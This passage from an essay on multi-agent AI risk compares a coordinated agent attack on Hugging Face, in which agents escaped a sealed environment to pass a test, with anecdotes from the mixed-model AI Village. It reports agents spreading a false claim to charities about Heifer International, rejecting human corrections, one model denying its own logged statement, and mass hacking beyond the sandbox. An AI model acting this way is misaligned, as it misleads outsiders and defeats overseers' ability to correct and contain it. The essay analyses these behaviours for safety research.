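Anderson also expects groups that form on their own to have more ambitious goals than typical agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and look for help. The July group partly fits this argument. Its members mostly sought each other out after getting stuck, but throughout the attack they kept to the modest aim of passing a test.

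### A village of mixed models

AI Village, started by a research initiative called AI Digest, has brought agents from several developers together for over a year. It began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day, on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others. The agents share a group chat and have their own computers, email and memory files. They usually spend one to three weeks working toward a common goal, such as raising money for charity or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes what an outside observer saw there.

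The agents cooperated readily, often to excess. Asked how they might use a tool for hiring people to do physical tasks, they first proposed a giant artwork visible from space, then a scavenger hunt. They praised one another's additions as brilliant, and within five minutes the plan included buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. The plan grew too large and failed. Agents from different developers can evidently talk one another into a bad idea, much as the copies in conformity experiments followed a majority.

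The agents also misled outsiders together. In the poverty project, they built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which may have been automatic. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and eventually told other organisations that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people. Kozobarich does not describe a plan to deceive anyone. The falsehood apparently grew as the agents repeated and built on earlier claims in their memory files.

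On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, they took this as an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. One agent later wrote in the Village's history that they had chosen to trust their collective experience over official statements. No one was harmed, but a group of different models had agreed to reject a correction from the people in charge.

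The agents quarrelled mainly in a game whose rules encouraged suspicion. Each day they rolled a virtual die in secret, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the code they were writing together. A DeepSeek agent mistook the spacing in GPT-5's work for a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also expelled Claude Code after a technical fault, and let the vote stand after an administrator explained what had happened.

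In one case, models from the same developer did not protect each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 immediately exposed it. Sonnet denied having said so, even when another Claude model produced the logs. Other agents then began to doubt the evidence, and the accuser apologised. The check failed because the group trusted Sonnet's confident denial over its own records.

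One observer chose these anecdotes from a long project, and there is no similar village made up of copies of one model to compare them with. But they suggest that mixing models does not reliably prevent false agreement, joint resistance to correction, or harm to outsiders.

### Would a mixed group have attacked?

AI Village and the July incident differ in almost everything that could affect danger, not only in their models.

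| | Hugging Face incident | AI Village |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two from one developer, with one supplying about 95% of the attackers | Several, from at least four developers |
| Size | About 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack | 27 agents |
| Task | Hacking into programs, often by an impossible route | Open-ended projects and games |
| Contact | Forbidden in principle, improvised in practice | Provided by the organisers |
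| Access | A sealed environment that agents broke out of, with product safeguards off | Ordinary computers, email and shared documents |
| Pressure | Pass or fail a test, with some agents running for days | Usually no clear score |

The Village's agents have had little reason to attack anyone, so the absence of attacks is not evidence that mixing models made them safe. The attack also does not show that the uniform group was more dangerous than a mixed one would have been with the same impossible tasks, server and missing safeguards. The July record does support a narrower concern, that a habit one model acquires in training can reappear in thousands of fresh instances. In a mixed group, the habit would reach only the agents running that model, unless they taught it to the others.

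Once the board existed, newcomers did not need to invent anything, because other agents gave them methods, assignments and reasons to join. GPT-5.6 Sol agents accepted this help, although they came from the same developer as the majority. Another company's agents might well have done the same, but this is unknown. AI Village's agents readily adopted one another's plans, which gives no reason to assume that another company's agents would have refused.

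It is also unclear how many willing agents the attack required, and the added risk from shared weights depends on that number. In the July attack, one agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and, the next day, the first way to read private files. Another was the first to run commands on the company's systems. Hundreds of others extended the attack and supplied tools and information, so having more agents clearly increased its scale. But a mixed group would have needed only a few agents as capable and persistent as these two to get inside.
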